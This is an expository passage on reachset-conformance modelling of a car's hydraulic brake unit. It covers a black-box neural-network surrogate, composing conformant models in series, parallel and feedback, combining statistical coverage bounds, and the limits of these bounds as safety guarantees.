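Suppliers don't always reveal how their components work. To imitate this, Lützow and colleagues discarded their equations for the hydraulic unit and trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons on the pressure data. The network predicts the next pressure from the last ten pressures and the last ten commands. They then made all 17 of its biases uncertain, added an uncertain reading error, and fitted the sizes of these 18 uncertainties as in the previous section.

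Only two uncertainty sizes were above zero, 1.74 for the bias of one hidden neuron and 0.34 for the reading error. Each predicted pressure becomes an input for later predictions, so uncertainty in this bias affects the rest of the run. The reachable sets enclosed the pressures in all eight tests but were wider than those of the physical model.

The experiment used all eight tests for both training and fitting, so none remained to check the result. With 18 sizes and eight runs, the coverage bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The experiment shows that the method can enclose the recorded behaviour of an unknown component, but not how well it predicts new behaviour.

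### Connecting conformant models

A car maker might get the hydraulic unit from one supplier and the brake pads from another. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting reachset-conformant models of the parts gives a conformant model of the whole system.

The hydraulic model's reachable sets contain every pressure that the real unit can produce at each time step. For any given sequence of pressures, the friction model's reachable sets contain every torque that the real brake can produce. When the two models are connected in series, the friction model receives all the pressures in the hydraulic model's sets. These include the real sequence, so the resulting torque sets contain the real torques.

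The third step has to include every series formed by taking one pressure from each time step's set, even series that the hydraulic model can't produce. In the pendulum section, for example, the real pendulum produced the readings (a, a) or (−a, −a), while a flawed but reachset-conformant model produced (a, −a) or (−a, a). If the next component adds the two readings, the real result is 2a or −2a, but connecting the models directly always gives 0. Combining the time steps freely gives −2a, 0 or 2a, which includes the real results. Connecting one simulation directly to another can therefore lose conformance, unless the models are trace conformant. The brake doesn't have this problem because its torque depends only on the current pressure.

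Parts in parallel receive the same input. Each model's sets contain its part's real outputs, so the set of all combinations of outputs from these sets contains the real combination. In a feedback loop, a part's output influences its later input, so the proof goes forward one time step at a time. If the sets contain the real outputs up to one step, they also contain the next input and therefore the next output. This works only if the feedback arrives at least one step later. We can build larger systems by repeating these three constructions.

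The statistical guarantees combine too. If the connected model misses a run, at least one part's model must have missed its share of it. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum of the parts' probabilities, even if the misses are related. For parts with k₁ and k₂ sizes, each fitted to n runs,

expected coverage ≥ 1 − (k₁ + k₂)/(n + 1).

This is the same bound as for fitting all the sizes together. The black-box hydraulic model has 18 sizes and the friction model has three, 21 in total, so 1,000 runs would guarantee 97.9% and 419 would guarantee 95%. Each part's test runs must resemble the conditions it operates under in the complete system. If a supplier tests the hydraulic unit only with slow pressure changes and the car requires sudden ones, the guarantee doesn't apply to the complete system.

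Fitting the parts separately saves work when there are many variants, but it produces larger sets. Three parts with ten variants each need 30 models, whereas modelling every complete system would take 1,000. The connected brake model gave wider torque ranges than the physical model, whose set sizes Lützow and colleagues had fitted jointly.

### Is this a guarantee?

Lützow and colleagues introduce the brake study by promising that safety properties proved on the model "transfer to the realized system". This transfer is not guaranteed for every run, because at 99.7% coverage the real brake can still leave the computed sets. A car that brakes 100 times a day would do so about twice a week. An engineer fitting three sizes would need about three million runs to get the expected rate below one in a million.

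A run can leave the model's reachable sets while its output stays far from the unsafe region. If the enclosure of those sets avoids that region, every unsafe run must leave the sets. The coverage bound is therefore also a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, and the true probability may be much higher.

Althoff wrote in 2023 that verifying reachset conformance is impossible for real systems and that checking it is the best available option. A finite number of perfect measurements could identify the model uniquely only in special cases, such as a linear system without disturbances or noise. Lützow and Althoff likewise describe conformance as established only for the given measurements. The scenario bounds add a probability to this check without assuming a particular error distribution, and the probability improves with more runs.

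That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands certainty from a finite number of tests. It doesn't help when conditions change, which Lützow and colleagues list among ConfID's limitations. For example, a million braking runs on dry roads can give an excellent guarantee for dry roads, but that guarantee doesn't cover braking on ice.
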